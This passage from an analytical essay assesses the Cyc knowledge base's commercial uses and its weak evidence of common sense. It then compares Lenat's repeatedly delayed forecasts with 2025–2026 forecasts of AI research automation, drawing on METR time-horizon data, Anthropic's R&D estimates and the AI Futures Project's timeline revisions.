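The Terrorism Knowledge Base, from the 2000s, is one of the clearest examples of what Cyc did in practice. It held facts about terrorist groups, their members and their attacks. Terrorism specialists entered the facts through forms, so they did not have to write logic. An analyst could then ask a question in English, and Cyc would turn it into a logical query, combine the stored facts to answer it, and show its reasoning.

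In the other application, Cycorp worked with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital that wanted to automate the search for patients suitable for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review gave the example of a doctor asking for "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", an operation that opens the sac around the heart. Cyc was meant to find the right patients and show the reasoning that led to each one. The developers had to add medical knowledge and a new interface. According to Cycorp, general knowledge helped Cyc translate long requests by working out how the parts fitted together and discarding readings that made no sense.

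These were useful jobs, and Cycorp supported itself with such work for decades. After it separated from the research consortium, it depended on government and corporate contracts, and its customers in 2002 included the Defense Department and a large drug maker. Liu estimates that military and intelligence agencies supplied about half of its funding before 2010 and that commercial customers have supplied all of it since 2016. Few small technology companies last that long. Cycorp outlasted the expert-systems companies that failed at the end of the 1980s, which is good evidence that the project was not worthless.

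OpenCyc counts less clearly in Lenat's favor. The version planned for 2002 had about 60,000 assertions, some 4 percent of Cyc's total at the time. In a November 2005 talk to the Ontolog Forum, an online community for people who build such knowledge bases, Lenat presented OpenCyc and ResearchCyc, a larger version for researchers, as ways to open Cyc to more people. He also raised the problem of how separate groups could combine their additions and settle their differences. OpenCyc grew, and its last version, from June 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, while ResearchCyc had five million.

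According to Davis, most of the facts in OpenCyc were taxonomic: they placed things in categories, as in "surgeons are doctors". Outsiders therefore received a large catalogue of concepts but few of the rules that were supposed to make Cyc intelligent. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, which left researchers with even less that they could use freely.

### Whether the applications needed common sense

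Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the few independent experts to test Cyc directly. In a short session in 1994, he found that its knowledge base included the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. Cyc had about a third as many assertions then as in 2002, and one session is a small sample. Still, Lenat had chosen to write knowledge by hand to capture facts this basic, and the project was already ten years old.

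Four years later Cyc easily won a Defense Department competition for intelligent databases. The mailing-list post *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* saw no conflict between the two results. According to the post, Cyc was very good at combining facts it already had, and the competition seemed to have involved entering about 300 pages of data and then answering questions about it. Pratt had asked about things nobody had prepared Cyc for. If this reading is right, the competition measured what Cycorp's staff could build for a known subject, while Pratt's questions came closer to measuring common sense.

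Davis and Marcus (2015) gave examples of the everyday knowledge that AI still lacked. One was whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, which any adult knows though almost nobody has ever read it. Davis thought Cyc should do well on problems of this kind, for instance by ruling out impossible readings or translations of a sentence. Success there would have impressed researchers even if the complete system was no better than its rivals. But he found the number of published examples "astonishingly small", and most of them combined facts about categories with simple limits on which categories can go together.

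Davis also proposed an evaluation to find out more. For a given everyday inference, evaluators would first ask whether Cyc had the knowledge it needed. If it did and still failed, they would ask whether its methods of inference were too weak, whether it took too long or whether it favored a wrong answer. The last two become more likely as a knowledge base grows, because every new rule is also a possible distraction. Cycorp lists several papers from 2016 to 2018 on guiding searches through very large collections of common-sense knowledge, so its researchers were working on this problem. Davis wanted four or five outside experts to spend several months each on the evaluation, with help from the Cyc team. Nine years later, Liu found that Cyc had never performed on a public benchmark.

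Wolfram's experience makes it harder to blame the lack of evidence on academic neglect. He wanted to connect Cyc to Wolfram|Alpha, his company's question-answering system, to solve problems such as how many marbles Mary has left if she starts with seven and three fall down a drain. Wolfram|Alpha could do the arithmetic, and Cyc was supposed to supply the fact that marbles are gone once they fall down a drain. Lenat promised access several times but never provided it, and eventually told Wolfram he was worried Wolfram would think Cyc was "bogus". In their conversations, Lenat tended to play down common sense and talk about defence, intelligence and healthcare, often describing specialised knowledge that Wolfram's company already had in systematic form.

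The customers' problems did involve some general knowledge. In work for financial firms, Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after learning from an organizational chart that two people had sat next to each other years earlier. It had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Lenat could fairly say that a specialist writing rules about securities trading might not think to include that one, and that Cyc was useful because it already had it. A sceptic could reply that a programmer could add the rule to an ordinary expert system in minutes once somebody noticed it was needed.

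Liu concludes that all of Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods from expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, and that no evidence shows its supposed higher intelligence gave Cycorp an advantage over companies such as Oracle or IBM. To settle the matter, someone could run the Cleveland Clinic system twice on the same requests, once with all of Cyc and once with only the medical knowledge and the rules written for that job. If the second version found nearly as many of the right patients, Cyc's millions of general assertions would be contributing little. Without such a comparison, Cycorp's long list of customers is good evidence that it could build useful expert systems but weak evidence that Cyc had the common sense Lenat set out to give it.

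## Where the two sides part, and what today's forecasts add

People can agree on every date in Cyc's record and still disagree about what it implies. Sceptics take the missed dates as a sign that forecasts tend to predict general AI too soon. Defenders of short timelines answer that Cyc failed because nobody can write down common sense by hand, and that this has little bearing on systems that learn.

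### A failed method and a failed timeline

Language models are the defenders' best evidence. These neural networks learn by predicting text, and they acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge without a hand-built base. Lenat argued in 1995 that this could not work. If police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence", readers take "they" to mean the police, but if the reason is "because they advocated violence", readers take it to mean the demonstrators. Readers can tell because of what they know about both groups, and Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions. He also thought a program could not pick up the missing knowledge by reading, since it would need that knowledge to understand what it read.

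Language models now handle sentences like these routinely. Lenat was right that this takes knowledge of the world, but wrong that statistical learning could not supply it. One of his examples suggests he was thinking of simple counts of neighbouring words. He wrote that a good word processor should notice that a boy in a story is resting his toes on a wooden dock, not a wooden "sock", even though toes and socks often appear together. Simple counts would indeed get this wrong, but a large network trained to predict the next word in billions of different sentences learns far more than which words appear together.

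Lenat also wrote that he took on Cyc reluctantly, after it was clear that AI technologies for language and learning "would probably never scale up". This was his view in the early 1980s, when most of the field was enthusiastic about those technologies. He was right about the programs of that time, but his view looked sound as a forecast about machine learning in general for only about thirty years, and then failed badly. By 1995 the field had turned pessimistic and Lenat had become hopeful, but only about learning that ran on top of Cyc. Both forecasts came from his belief that learning needs a hand-built base of knowledge. Anyone who cites him as a warning about expert confidence should count both that he was too pessimistic about machines that learned without Cyc and that he was too optimistic about Cyc.

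Lenat was better at predicting what computers would do than how they would do it. The 1995 article described word processors that would turn an outline into finished paragraphs and, a decade later, flag promises the author had made but not kept. It also described game characters with hobbies, moods and memories of their own lives. Language models can now do all of this without Cyc, a little over two decades after the date Lenat gave for flagging unkept promises.

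A formula helps to separate the method from the timeline. The chance that general AI arrives by a forecaster's date is

*m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *o*

where *m* is the chance that the forecaster's method works at all, *d* is the chance that it works by the date if it does, and *o* is the chance that some other method gets there in time if it does not. With *m* at 0.8, *d* at 0.75 and *o* at 0.1, the total is 62 percent. If Cyc persuades us that researchers overrate their own methods, and we lower *m* to 0.5, the total falls to about 43 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but Cyc is mainly evidence about *m*. It gives us little evidence about *d*, because the method never worked, and almost none about *o*.

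General AI was more than forty years away in 1984, but the failure of one method could not have shown that. Cyc does show that an eminent researcher can set *m* far too high and keep it there for decades. Current forecasters could make the same mistake, since nobody yet knows whether today's methods will lead to AGI. The precedent is weaker for them, however, because today's methods have already produced systems with a wide range of abilities, which Cyc never did.

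Lenat's last position, from the year he died, was again about method. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) called the abilities of language models "often uncanny" but objected that the models learn to produce plausible answers, which are not always correct. A system like Cyc derives its answers step by step from curated facts, so a person can inspect each step and see where the knowledge came from. They concluded that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine the two approaches. This claim was narrower than the one from 1995. It is also harder to test, even though they listed 16 requirements for future AI, because people can disagree about how reliable a system must be to count as trustworthy.

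Lenat's co-author, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, later made a pessimistic judgement that failed much faster. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored recent predictions and counted the former Google chief Eric Schmidt among the few who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Lenat and Marcus thought language models were weak at long chains of reasoning, so this counts against their view more than fluent writing would.

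### A threshold then and a threshold now

Many current forecasters expect AI research to reach something like Cyc's takeover point. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they would build better systems, which would do the research even faster.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into steps. Better models supply more research labor, which increases the total research effort unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. More effort then produces better models. Cyc's loop was simpler. The more the program knew, the more it would understand of what it read, and the more it would learn.

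Lenat had already seen this kind of loop stall. His Automated Mathematician, a 1976 program, started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, then ran out of interesting things to do. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb but ran into similar limits. Lenat decided that such programs knew too little. The takeover forecast therefore depended on a program with enough knowledge being able to keep going. According to Lenat's own theory, nobody could test this until people had entered the knowledge.

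In the meantime, Cyc's team mainly reported measures of human work, such as assertions entered and person-years spent. But the forecast depended on how much Cyc could learn from a page of text without help, and the team published no running measure of that.

Today's forecasters can point to measurements of what AI systems do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on mostly software tasks and uses those times to work out a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

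The trend looks more reliable than the individual horizons. In a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human completion times had a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people. The reanalysis could not rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

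The same multiple of task length can also add very different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons came from models crossing this easy range. Recent models are well past it, so this is not a reason to discount their growth.

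The larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's pace. Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October, which a fixed lag between test results and real work would not explain.

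METR's own results point to a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next requires this kind of judgement, which developers find hard to train because they can't check the answers automatically.

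Forecasters who rely on task length also do not know what length will be enough, just as Lenat did not know how many assertions Cyc needed. His figure rose from one million to 100 million. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used METR's horizons to predict when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. In August, its members Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon this would take, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

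Measurements of the loop avoid some of this difficulty. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

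The biggest difference from Cyc is that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research while people still do much of the work. Lenat was forecasting what would happen once Cyc's reading began to speed up its growth, and nobody ever reported that it had. If so, a forecaster today can watch whether the effect grows, instead of waiting for a threshold to find out whether it exists.

Anthropic's 26 percent figure does not mean that Claude can replace the company's researchers. If much of the research work is engineering and familiar kinds of experiment, a model could lead a quarter of it and still be as poor at choosing what to study as METR's evaluation-design task suggests. A loop that accelerates for long probably needs good judgement about what to study, so METR's task bears more directly on the threshold than Anthropic's figure does.

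Outsiders also have better access than they had to Cyc, which almost nobody outside the company evaluated. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, saying it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. For the November assessment, METR saw confidential material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to say which conclusions depended on redacted material, and it warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have an independent judgement of the speed-up but cannot check most of the data behind it.

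Current forecasters have also publicly graded their own predictions, which Lenat's team did not do with its 1985 tests. The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Ten months after it appeared, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. They had helped write the scenario they were grading, but they reported a shortfall and gave a number that others could dispute.

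It will be harder to tell whether the threshold itself has been reached. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the best ones without AI. Nobody can directly observe that preference. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so if someone does, the date could pass without proving the forecast wrong. But if leading companies press ahead through 2027 and still depend on human researchers for their main ideas, the forecast will have failed.

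Lenat expected a successful Cyc to spread quickly to ordinary computers, and some current forecasters expect large effects soon after AI reaches the threshold they forecast. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes that the effects would follow so quickly in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A forecaster could therefore predict progress in AI research correctly but misjudge how fast the rest of the world changes.

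### Which way the dates move

Lenat's takeover date kept moving later. The AI Futures Project said it would revise its forecasts in both directions, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that they had moved earlier after a period of moving later. The table mixes three kinds of milestone, so the rows are only roughly comparable. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather lose its human programmers than lose.

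| When | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year; median dates somewhat later | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) | AI Futures Project |
| About April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | AI Futures Project |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 percent before 2029 (Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member) | Lifland and colleagues |
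| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors | Lifland and colleagues |

Between January and April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time left until an automated coder from nearly four years to a little over two, whereas Lenat's estimate of the time left barely shrank in seventeen years.

Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to push a date back next year, they already have a reason to push it back now. Lenat's revisions failed this test, because by 2002 an outsider who had followed them could have guessed that the next one would also be a delay. The AI Futures Project did better, although it repeatedly moved its dates earlier in 2026, which may mean that it was slow to react to the evidence.

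The size of the latest revision is a reason for caution. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues then calculated from METR's report that it was. They kept the model, selected the runs that matched the new figure, and got a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. A model that was just so wrong is a weak guide to the following year, and they reached no firm conclusion about why it had failed. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast does not depend on that model alone. But METR's report influenced their views more than anything else, and readers cannot see most of the evidence for it.

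Other forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake from Lenat's and underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI appears to have done so less than two years after the survey. In August 2025, Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 percent by September of that year.

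Todd found that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to eighteen, up to three times as long. Lenat expected the takeover within ten years, and it had not happened after forty. Todd's comparison covers about 18 months and relies heavily on test scores and revenue, so it is better evidence about forecasts for the next year or two than about dates for AGI.

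The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he explained that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Three days later he published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), in which Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040.

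Erdil expects AI to keep improving. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online store for computer games, and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. But he doubts that the feedback loop can sustain itself through software improvements alone. AI systems would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data, with gains continuing through many orders of magnitude. He thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence in this, and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years.

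Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. He thinks progress would then accelerate and current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, would disappear fairly quickly.

Davidson, who in 2021 gave AGI about an 8 percent chance by 2036, takes a position between them. After METR's report he became much more confident that AI research would be automated early, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He reasoned that a doubling of speed from extra labor rules out the strongest claims that computing power is a bottleneck, but that a bottleneck could still appear later, and some new methods may only work with much larger training runs. Lenat's forecast failed at the corresponding step, because Cyc kept growing but never began to drive its own growth.

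Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than their dates of 2027 and 2040 make it seem. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Both men agreed that this was not a huge difference. Most of the early probability in either forecast comes from the chance that the loop takes off. Someone who thinks this a little more likely than not will have a median within a few years, but a forecaster who gives it a one-in-five chance must get the rest of the probability from slower progress, which moves the median back by more than a decade.
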